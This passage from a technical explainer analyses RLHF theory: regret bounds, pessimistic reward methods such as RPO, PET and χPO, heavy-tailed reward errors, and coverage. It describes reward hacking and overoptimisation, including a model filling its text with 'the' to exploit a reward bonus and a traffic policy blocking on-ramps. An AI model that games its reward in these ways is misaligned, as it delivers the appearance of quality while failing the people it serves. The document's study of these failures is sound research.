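1. Since π̂ is the exact maximiser, its worst-case value is at least that of π.
2. The minimisation against π̂ could have picked the true reward, so π̂'s worst-case value is at most what the true reward would give it. This step needs realisability.
3. Let r be the function that the minimisation picks against π. Combining the first two steps, the regret is at most the error of r on π's advantage over the baseline, plus β · KL(π, π₀), plus (L(true reward) − L(r))/η.
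4. If r has a root-mean-square error of x on the compared pairs, its error on π's advantage is at most D · x. But a function with a large x also fits the data worse, which makes the last term smaller by an amount proportional to x²/η. The two effects together can add at most a multiple of η · D². Sampling noise adds a multiple of ι²/(N · η), and setting η proportional to ι/√N balances them.

The factor (1 + e^R)² enters in the fourth step because the size of a large reward gap is hard to infer from choices. The analysis uses the fact that an error of x in a reward difference changes the probability of a choice by at least x/(1 + e^R)².

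### How many comparisons the bound requires

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* restates the theorem informally as regret of order e^(2R) · C/√N. If R = 1, so that annotators prefer the best possible response to the worst 73% of the time, and D = 2 and ι² = 20, the full version with its constants gives a bound of about 189/√N. This leaves out the KL term, which is tiny here. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes roughly 3.6 million comparisons.

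The two datasets in the paper's experiments contain about 60,000 and 7,000 comparisons. The bound is 0.77 with 60,000 comparisons and 2.3 with 7,000. The reward only ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound of 2.3 is vacuous.

These inputs are favourable. With R = 5, where the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time, reducing regret to a tenth of the range would take about 370 billion comparisons. A complexity term of 20 corresponds to a small family of about 24 million functions (for δ = 0.05). For a linear reward with 4,000 features, the term would be in the tens of thousands, and N grows in proportion to the term.

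Much of this comes from loose constants. The smallest slope of the choice probability is e^R/(1 + e^R)², which is e^R times the value that the analysis uses. Using the exact slope in the same argument divides the required N by e^(2R), which reduces the 3.6 million to about 485,000 and the 370 billion to about 17 million.

The calculation shows that the theorem can't certify a typical training run. Such a run may still succeed, because the theorem gives a number of comparisons that is sufficient in the worst case, and developers get useful models from far fewer. The theorem's form is more useful. It shows that halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons, and that coverage matters only for the policy one wants to compete with.

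### From the max-min problem to DPO plus a supervised loss

Nobody can solve the max-min problem directly for a language model, so Liu and colleagues first move the minimisation over rewards to the outside. This leaves the solution unchanged if the reward family is compact and the objective is suitably convex in r. A linear family meets the convexity condition.

For a fixed reward, the inner maximisation now has the solution that DPO relies on, the exponential tilt of the reference policy. Its value is β · log Z, where Z is the tilt's normalising constant for the prompt. The tilt also implies r(b) = β · log(π(b)/π₀(b)) + β · log Z. After substitution, log Z cancels, and apart from a constant what remains is

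DPO loss + η · β · (average of −log π(b) over baseline responses).

Regularized preference optimization (RPO) uses the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, so the extra term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on those responses.

In the three-response example from the discussion of DPO, the DPO loss was the same for a policy that gave the two compared responses 49% probability each and one that gave them 1% each. The SFT term is 0.71 for the first policy and 4.61 for the second, so the combined loss favours the policy that puts most of its probability on the compared responses.

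The practical version drops several of the theorem's assumptions. A neural network's reward functions don't form a convex family, so the swap is unproven, and gradient training may not find the exact minimum. DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π₀), isn't constrained to lie between 0 and R. The theorem prescribes η and β as functions of N, but the researchers chose η = 0.005 by performance on held-out data and kept the β they used for DPO.

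The experiments compared RPO with DPO on two models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged responses to 150 held-out prompts and preferred RPO's to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 comparisons the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures win rates against a version of GPT-4, RPO's length-controlled score was 23.3% to DPO's 21.2% for one model and 15.5% to 15.4% for the other.

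DPO sharply lowered the probability of the preferred responses during training, while RPO kept it much higher. This is the paper's direct evidence about overoptimisation, but the result is expected because RPO's SFT term rewards that probability. The experiments had no gold reward for checking whether quality rose and then fell.

Other groups later ran RPO as a baseline and got mixed results. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) reports four comparisons, in which adding the SFT loss to DPO lowered its length-controlled AlpacaEval score three times and raised it once.

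### When good responses look bad

Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two ways sparse data can mislead training, which they call Type I and Type II reward hacking. In Type I, a bad response looks good because it won a rare comparison by luck, and in Type II, a good response looks bad because it lost one.

One example of overrated bad responses has three possible responses, the best of which appears often in the data. DPO, its variants IPO and SimPO, and a variant with a chi-squared penalty still lose more than 0.15 in reward with a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%, at any dataset size N. This bound looks like the product of 1/e, for a pair that makes up 1/N of the data distribution appearing exactly once, and 1/(1 + e), for the annotator then preferring a response that is worse by one point. Staying close to the initial model doesn't prevent the failure. The chi-squared method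 has a guarantee, but it assumes that the comparisons come from the initial model's own responses, which isn't the case here.

In the case of underrated good responses, the initial model is already the best available and favours a response that the data rarely include. That response loses its one comparison, and training lowers its probability. The methods above and DPO with the SFT loss all lose more than 0.1 with the same probability. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' theorem, which only guarantees matching policies that the data cover, and the data hardly cover this initial model.

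The POWER method keeps the max-min structure but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, in which each response's weight is inversely proportional to its length. The main term of its guarantee has the same (1 + e^R)² · (D² + 1) factor. The logarithm of maximum length times vocabulary size replaces the KL term, so the bound no longer gets worse when the comparison policy is far from the initial model.

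POWER finds the best policy in the first construction. In the second construction, it still loses more than 0.2 because its pessimism is designed to correct scores that are too high, and here the score is too low.

To address that problem, they add dynamic labels. During training, the label of each pair drifts towards the value at which its gradient would be zero. The model learns the preference in the data if a pair is common enough to be learned before its label has moved much, but roughly keeps its initial preference if the pair is rare. The parameter γ sets how rare a pair must be to count as untrustworthy. The right γ depends on whether the initial model or the data is more trustworthy, which can't be determined from the comparisons alone.

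In tests with Llama-3-8B, POWER with dynamic labels scored 4.5 to 13 points higher than DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The largest gain, from 18.5% to 31.5%, came on a small existing dataset. Not all of this gain is due to pessimism, since on the same dataset SimPO, which also normalises by length but lacks POWER's guarantee, reached 25.4%, and POWER without dynamic labels reached 29.6%.

### Pessimism without a KL penalty

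If the reward model is already pessimistic, a KL penalty may be redundant. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) test this idea in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model before any policy training. At each step, PET draws several responses per prompt, picks the one the current reward model scores highest, and lowers its score relative to that of a reference response. Meanwhile, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons.

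Best-of-n selection simplifies the mathematics because the inner maximisation has a known solution. For any reward function r, choosing the sample with the highest r gives the highest average r of any policy that selects from n samples. This leaves only a minimisation over reward functions. The resulting regret bound has the same form as that of Liu and colleagues, without the KL term.

The main experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A judge model compared its summaries with human ones.

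| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse and the pessimistic one did not, which is strong evidence that PET removed errors the optimiser would otherwise have exploited. But the best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. PET did better on a film-review task where the score that generated the labels was also the measure of success. Unpenalised PPO on PET's reward model reached 98.3% positive reviews, against 95.0% for DPO, 93.5% for RPO and 91.8% for PPO with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

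The unpenalised PPO policy still performed well at a KL of 114, the most striking result in the table, but this is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't explain. The theorem covers best-of-n selection. Best-of-64, the setting PET used in training, has a KL of at most about 3.2 from the policy it samples, so the PPO policy is well outside the guarantee.

### Dropping the assumption of a perfect optimiser

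The regret bounds so far also assume that training reaches the exact optimum. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyse the gradient steps instead. They use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result changes when one training prompt is replaced by another. If the result changes little, performance on the training prompts is a good guide to performance on new ones.

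The main assumption is feature coverage. With n training prompts, the part of any response's features that lies outside the directions seen in training must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. For a linear reward and the usual KL-penalised objective, the shortfall from the best policy is then of order n^(−1/2), with no explicit dependence on the number of features. Optimising by gradient ascent for T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/4), or T^(−1/8) when each step uses a single random prompt. Making this term as small as the first takes about n² steps, or n⁴ with single-prompt steps, which for 1,000 prompts means about a million or a trillion steps.

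But this analysis assumes that the true reward of every response is available during training. There is no reward model to exploit, so the result concerns generalisation to new prompts and doesn't bound overoptimisation. The researchers tested it only in small simulations.

### The objection that pessimism blocks real improvement

A response unlike anything in the data may be bad, or it may be better than anything in the data. Pessimism penalises the response in either case, so it can prevent a policy from making real improvements. In a mild example from the PET experiment, adding a KL penalty to an already pessimistic reward model lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%.

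Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that guarding against the worst-case value is the mistake. They instead minimise worst-case regret over the same set of plausible rewards, where regret is the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best policy for a given reward. A reward that scores every response badly then has little influence on the choice of policy, because no policy could do well under it.

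Suppose the reward model scores two responses 0.8 and 0.5, and the true scores may differ from these by up to 0.5 in total. The policy with the best worst-case value gives each response 50% probability, regardless of which scores higher, because an even split limits the loss if either true score is lower than estimated. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring response 80% probability. Its regret is at most 0.16, compared with 0.4 for the even split and 0.2 for always choosing the higher-scoring response. As the allowed error grows, this policy also moves towards an even split.

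For a general list of responses, the worst case raises the score of a single response, the one that maximises (proxy reward − δ · probability under the policy), where δ is the allowed error. The training algorithm approximates this response from samples and adds a bonus to its reward. Training otherwise follows standard GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt.

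In the researchers' experiment, the new method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, against 1.27 for plain GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the method that guards against worst-case value. The last figure supports the objection, since that form of pessimism did worse than no pessimism. It is weaker evidence against the methods of Zhu and colleagues or Liu and colleagues, because those are pessimistic only where comparisons are scarce, whereas the method that scored 0.79 allows the same total error for every prompt, regardless of how many comparisons support the scores.

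## The KL penalty when reward errors have heavy tails

Most training runs leave the reward model unchanged and use a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference. In gold-model experiments, this penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail much more badly when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Some policies then have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference, but no more true reward than the reference.

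### What makes a tail heavy

The error of a response is its proxy reward minus its true reward. Under the reference policy, the error varies from response to response, and its tail is the probability that it exceeds some large value t. The tail is heavy if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

e^(at) · P(error > t) → ∞ for every a > 0.

A tail that isn't heavy is called light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. A lognormal distribution has a heavy tail, and so does any distribution whose tail shrinks like a power of t, such as 1/t³.

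Exponential decay separates light tails from heavy ones here because KL divergence contains a logarithm. Suppose the reference policy gives some set of responses probability q, and a new policy gives it a larger but still small probability p. This change adds about p · log(p/q) to the KL divergence. If these responses have an error of t, the change also raises the average proxy reward by about p · t. With a light tail, log(1/q) grows at least in proportion to t, so the KL divergence per unit of proxy reward gained does not approach zero. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this ratio approaches zero as t increases.

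### High proxy reward at almost no KL

The proof is by construction. It assumes that the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy and an average of zero, and it starts with any number c.

1. Pick a threshold t, and let q be the reference probability of a proxy reward above t.
2. Raise the total probability of the responses above t from q to c/t, multiplying each by the same factor, and scale down all the others.
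3. This moves a probability of c/t − q from responses that average less than zero to responses that score more than t. The average proxy reward therefore rises by at least c − tq. Since the reference average is finite, tq goes to zero as t grows.
4. The KL is at most (c/t) · log(1/q), because the scaled-down responses contribute a negative amount.
5. A heavy tail means that log(1/q) is below at for any a > 0 once t is large enough. The KL is then below ac, and a can be as small as we like.

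A language model can represent a policy that reweights whole responses, even though it chooses one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues set each next-token probability to its conditional probability, given the preceding tokens, under the reweighted distribution. This leaves the KL divergence over whole responses unchanged.

A second theorem shows that if the true reward has a light tail, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy can change the average true reward only by a tiny amount.

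For example, suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy raises this probability to 1/√t. The last column repeats the calculation for a light tail, e^(−t). All rows count a reward above t as exactly t.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Average proxy reward | KL, heavy tail | C, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
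| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.06 | 10^4 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.22 | 10^8 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.034 | 10^12 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0045 | 10^16 | 10,000 |

With the heavy tail, the proxy reward rises a thousandfold while the KL falls. If the true reward runs from 0 to 1, it can change by at most the probability in the second column, which is 0.0001 in the last row. But the coverage coefficient C rises steeply, which is the reason for replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence.

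The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed penalty weight, proxy reward and KL would more likely grow together. They think true reward is more likely to stay near its starting level when the trainer adjusts the penalty to hold KL at a target, as some PPO implementations do. They tried this on a 1-billion-parameter model with a KL target of 0.5, adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often "the" appeared. The completions filled up with "the", and the proxy reward passed 10^9. However, they had built in the heavy tail themselves, and clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

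### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result, which assumes that the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the true reward of the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero.

The exponential tilt shows why. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(proxy/β), which equals e^(true/β) · e^(error/β). Under independence, the second factor has no effect on how the true reward is distributed, so the policy favours high true reward exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. (This argument needs both factors to have finite averages, as they do for normal distributions.)

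Much depends on independence. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But nearly all extreme scores come from responses inside the interval, so selecting ever higher scores can't push the average true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but high scores favour the top of the interval, which makes it 1.)

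Dependence between error and true reward can also do harm. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that if errors are normally distributed but vary most among the worst responses, best-of-N selection eventually does worse than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains why Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed, but the conditions for their result presumably exclude cases like the two above.

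### Do real reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They examined the reward because nobody can observe the error directly. A light-tailed reward is good evidence of light-tailed errors, since a heavy tail in the error would also appear in the reward unless the true reward happened to cancel it.

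They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short responses from Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia rewards looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's rewards for the Llama responses. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a tail heavier than a normal distribution's.

Random sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so the researchers also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, against a base reward of −0.33, and a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in proxy reward at a KL of 13.35. To add one point at a KL of 1, a response this improbable would need a reward of about 1,300.

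This is reasonable evidence about two models that are now old and small, but weaker evidence about current ones. A sample of 16,000 can't reveal a heavy tail that begins with responses rarer than about one in 16,000, and training can make much rarer responses common. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Later work hasn't settled the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, observe that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With these modified rewards, the gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. However, they found heavier tails without this modification when they trained a policy adversarially against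 a reward model from 2025.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated reward tails for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and used "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, so their results don't show whether reward errors can be enormous.

Gui and colleagues instead measured outcomes on tasks with checkable answers. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, the highest-scoring responses were rarely worse than average, and the exceptions were all in code generation. But the test used 32 responses per prompt, which is also too few to sample far into the tail.

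Heavy-tailed errors therefore look unlikely among responses that the reference policy gives fairly often, but nobody has ruled them out among responses that only strong optimisation reaches. A developer can avoid the problem by clipping the reward, but the clipped reward ignores real differences in quality beyond the limit.

### Global and local coverage

A bounded reward is also the crucial assumption in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares online RLHF with offline contrastive methods such as DPO. Online RLHF samples from the current policy throughout training and scores the samples with a reward model, while the offline methods learn only from a fixed set of comparisons. Both are meant to maximise true reward minus β · KL, and regret is measured on that objective.

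Global coverage means that π/π₀ is at most C for every policy π and every response, where π₀ is the reference policy. For each response, there is a policy that gives it with probability 1, so the reference must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

Let ε be the mean squared error of the reward model, or of DPO's implicit reward, on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order C · √ε for both methods, with the global C for DPO and the local C for online RLHF. They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage.

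Their counterexample has one prompt and three responses. In a simple version, the reference policy gives the first two responses a probability of 50% each and the third a probability of zero. The first two have the same true reward, so the best policy also splits evenly between them. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by a small amount s on both, the trained policy gives each of them a probability of 50% · e^(−s/β), and the remaining probability goes to the third response. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 puts 9.5% on the third response, and an error of 0.1 puts 63% there. Comparisons between the first two can't correct this error. DPO's rewards here are nearly right in absolute terms too, unlike in Rafailov and colleagues' three-response example.

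The KL is infinite, and the objective minus infinity, only because the reference never gives the third response. A language model gives every response some probability. If the reference gave the third response once in 10 billion draws, the policy that gives it 9.5% of the time would have a KL of 1.9 and a penalty of only 0.19. The damage would then depend mainly on how bad the third response is.

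Online RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so it penalises any probability that moves to the third response. DPO's regularisation acts only on responses in the data.

### Why the learned reward must be bounded

Online RLHF would fail in the same way if the learned reward for the third response could grow without limit, because the reward would eventually outweigh any penalty. Song and colleagues therefore assume that the learned reward lies between −B and B, citing the clipping and normalisation that are standard in PPO training. DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π₀), has no comparable limit.

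A reward bounded by B in absolute value keeps the policy near the reference. For the exponential tilt, KL equals the policy's average of r/β minus log Z, where Z is the normalising constant. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the reference policy's average of r/β. The KL is therefore at most 2B/β, so local coverage within that distance is enough.

Local coverage remains a very strong assumption, and both the global and local bounds are vacuous in the paper's summarisation experiment. Responses there have up to 53 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^249 possible responses of that length, so the global C is at least 10^249. A policy can produce the least likely response about once in 570 draws and still have a KL of only 1, so the local C is at least 10^246.

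Applying the reward bound |r| ≤ B directly to the tilt gives a better result. The ratio π/π₀ equals e^(r/β)/Z, and Z is at least e^(−B/β), so the ratio never exceeds e^(2B/β), however many responses there are. With B = 1, this limit is about 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. A guarantee based on this limit is therefore informative only when the penalty is strong, and it assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

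### Adding online samples to DPO

Song and colleagues also propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which extends DPO with a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the current policy. It needs no reward model or new labels. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with three runs per setting and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
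| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The lower KL is expected, since HyPO penalises it directly. The higher win rates are better evidence that online samples help, though HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, HyPO scored 30.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 28.4% for DPO. HyPO also used a length penalty in that experiment, so the KL term may not explain the whole gain. None of these experiments varied coverage or the bound on the reward, so they don't test the theorem's conditions.

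Coverage of every response matters less when rewards generalise. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, the researchers compared only the first 50, and the best response was among the other 50. DPO and an online method both raised its probability. With 500 responses that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about which of them were good.

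### A rare response with a large error

An example in the appendix of Song and colleagues' paper connects the two papers. The reference policy gives one response with probability 1/n⁴, and the reward model overrates that response by n but scores every other response correctly. The mean squared error is n²/n⁴ = 1/n², which shrinks as n grows. The probability of the error falls only as a power of its size, as in a heavy-tailed distribution.

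Suppose that all true rewards are zero and β = 1. For n = 10, the mean squared error is 0.01, and the exponentially tilted policy gives the overrated response 69% of the time. For n = 20, the mean squared error is 0.0025, but the tilted policy gives that response 99.97% of the time. The second reward model is more accurate on the reference policy's responses but worse to optimise. Clipping the reward at 1 reduces the overrated response's probability to 0.03% for n = 10 and 0.002% for n = 20.

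The failure that Kwa and colleagues describe and the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove both depend on how large the reward error can be on responses the reference policy rarely produces. In three PPO runs, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* found that the proxy agreed with the gold model on only 58% to 62% of pairs that included a response unlike the proxy's training data, which suggests that reward models are less reliable on such responses. But agreement rates only show how often the proxy misranks a pair, while the theorems depend on how far off its scores are.

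Clipping limits the size of an error but doesn't remove it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) simulated a proxy that reversed the order of the best responses and ranked all others correctly. Results looked acceptable at small KL, but the win rate collapsed as the KL grew, even though every reward stayed between 0 and 1.

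## The chi-squared penalty and proxies that correlate with the true reward

In the paper on KL-regularisation, Huang and colleagues change DPO's penalty to limit the coverage coefficient C. The policies in the heavy-tailed construction had a very small KL but a very large C, so this penalty would rule them out. The method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), differs from DPO by one line of code, and its regret bound requires coverage of only the comparison policy.

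### One changed line in DPO

DPO treats β · log z as the implicit reward of a response, where z = π/π₀, while χPO uses β · (z + log z). χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in a comparison at ±2R, where the true reward ranges from 0 to R. The rest of the loss is the same.

The new formula follows from the penalty. Suppose training penalises β times the average of a convex function f(z) over the reference policy's responses. Under a mild condition on f, the best policy satisfies

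reward = β · f′(z) + a constant for each prompt.

The KL penalty, which gives DPO, corresponds to f(z) = z log z, with derivative log z + 1. Huang and colleagues add ½(z − 1)², whose average is (C − 1)/2. Its derivative is z − 1, so the two derivatives sum to z + log z. They keep the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward fails. The weight on the KL term can be very small without weakening the guarantee.

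With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is 11 times. In the earlier example with one overrated bad response, that response has a probability of 99.6% under a KL penalty and 8.7% under the mixed penalty at β = 0.05.

### Why the penalty acts as pessimism

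The average reward error under a policy is at most √(C · MSE). A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so for any β > 0

√(C · MSE) ≤ β · C/2 + MSE/(2β).

The true reward of every policy is therefore at least its proxy reward minus β · C/2, minus a term that is the same for all policies. Because that term doesn't depend on the policy, maximising proxy reward minus β · C/2 also maximises this lower bound on the true reward. This is a form of pessimism that doesn't require a set of plausible reward functions or a max-min problem. A KL penalty does not give a lower bound of this kind.

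χPO never fits a separate reward model, so the proof needs one more step. Any policy with bounded implicit rewards is the exact optimum of the mixed-penalty objective for its own implicit reward, because the formula above defines that reward. Fitting the policy to the comparisons therefore fits a reward and solves the penalised problem at once. The proof still assumes that training finds the policy with the highest likelihood.

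### The theorem and its assumptions

With n comparisons, a class of K policies and a well-chosen β, the regret is with probability at least 1 − δ at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(K/δ)/n).

Here C is the value for the comparison policy, and V bounds the difference between the implicit rewards of any two responses to the same prompt. The theorem assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses, and that the policy class contains the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty (realisability).

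The limit V keeps z below roughly V/β for every policy in the class, so it seems to assume the conclusion. Huang and colleagues reply that their target policy has z of at most about 1 + R/β, so a developer could remove every policy with a larger ratio and keep realisability. DPO's target can have a ratio of e^(R/β), so for DPO, limiting the ratio conflicts with realisability. A developer can measure a real language model's implicit rewards on sampled responses, but the limit must hold for every possible response.

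The best β depends on the comparison policy's C, which nobody knows in advance. If β is set without knowing C, the bound grows with C instead of √C. The bound is also loose at realistic scales. If the constant is 1, R = 1, V = 2, C = 2 and the logarithm is 20, it takes about 870,000 comparisons to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. A comparison policy at a KL of 10 has a C of at least 22,000, so the same guarantee would take more than 9 billion.

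Finally, annotators must choose according to a reward, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be circular, coverage of the target policy isn't enough for any algorithm. Huang and colleagues construct two problems with well-covered solutions and show that every algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it is given.

### Why a larger KL weight is not enough

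At the same β, the mixed penalty is stronger than a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that using DPO with a larger β is not an equally good substitute for the mixed penalty, and they illustrate the problem with one prompt and four responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
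| Filler | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The reward model can represent only these two reward functions. For large n, there is about a 13% chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears in n comparisons. In that case, both functions fit the data equally well, and the developer may end up with the wrong one. The comparison policy always gives the safe response, so it earns 0.5 and has C = 2.

With n = 100 and β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum gives the bad response 60% of the time and has a true reward of 0.20. It also lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% to 40%, much as DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses in real training. The optimum under the mixed penalty gives the bad response only 3% of the time and has a true reward of 0.47.

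A larger KL weight helps here. With β = 0.22, or about 1/log n, the KL-penalised policy earns 0.42. With β at 1/(2 log n) or below, it loses about 0.25 or more, no matter how large n is. The KL weight must therefore shrink very slowly as the amount of data grows, which hurts performance on other prompts.

Suppose a second prompt has two equally common responses whose true rewards differ by 1/(2 log n), and the reward model scores both correctly. If β is at least 1/(2 log n), the policy still picks the worse response at least 27% of the time, so its regret is at least 0.13/log n. Whatever β is, the regret on one of the two prompts is at least of order 1/log n, which halves only when the number of comparisons grows from n to n². χPO's regret is of order 1/√n, which halves when the number of comparisons quadruples.

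Huang and colleagues rule out every β with a more elaborate construction. They also show that DPO with an added SFT loss, the form RPO uses, has no such guarantee without convexity, which neural networks lack.

### How χPO compares with DPO in training

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge and three runs per setting. The table gives win rates against a baseline.

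| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerates long training and weak regularisation far better, as the theory predicts. But its best result is only 0.7 points above DPO's, which is within the standard error, so a developer who tunes DPO carefully would gain little in this setting. χPO also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05, so the penalty doesn't remove overoptimisation entirely. And since the same β is a stronger penalty in χPO, rows with equal β overstate the benefit of changing its form.

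### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a chi-squared penalty from a different assumption. They require only that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward under a base policy, which for a language model is usually the reference policy. The proxy can be a learned reward model or a hand-written formula.

This requirement excludes scores that never tracked the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. This is narrower than overoptimisation. If the true reward rises to 1 above the base policy's and then falls to 0.2 above it, that is overoptimisation but not reward hacking.

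One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two correlate under ordinary driving. A policy that optimises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which lets cars on the motorway move freely but prevents those on the ramps from ever reaching their destinations.

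### A lower bound from the correlation

Write ρ for the correlation, and measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. With χ² = C − 1,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, proxy − ρ · true, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By Cauchy-Schwarz, moving to the new policy can raise the average of this part by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the bound. The result is the earlier bound on the change in average error, with correlation in place of squared error.

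Suppose ρ = 0.8, so that √(1 − ρ²) = 0.6. If the proxy gain is 2 and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 0.6 · 2)/0.8 = 1. If χ² is 25 with the same proxy gain, the lower bound is (2 − 0.6 · 5)/0.8 = −1.25, so the policy may be worse than the base. For a proxy gain of 2, the bound guarantees improvement only when χ² is below about 11.

The first case arises when a proxy approves one response in five and the new policy gives only approved responses, in the same proportions as before. Its proxy gain is the largest possible for that χ², because no policy can have a proxy gain above √χ². In the second case, the policy has moved far enough that its proxy gain could have been 5, but the gain is only 2. Much of the movement did not raise the proxy reward, and it may have lowered the true reward.

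The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple for a higher correlation. This protects against reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that the true reward will improve. For every correlation ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound isn't positive for any policy.

### Can a policy this close to the base do anything new?

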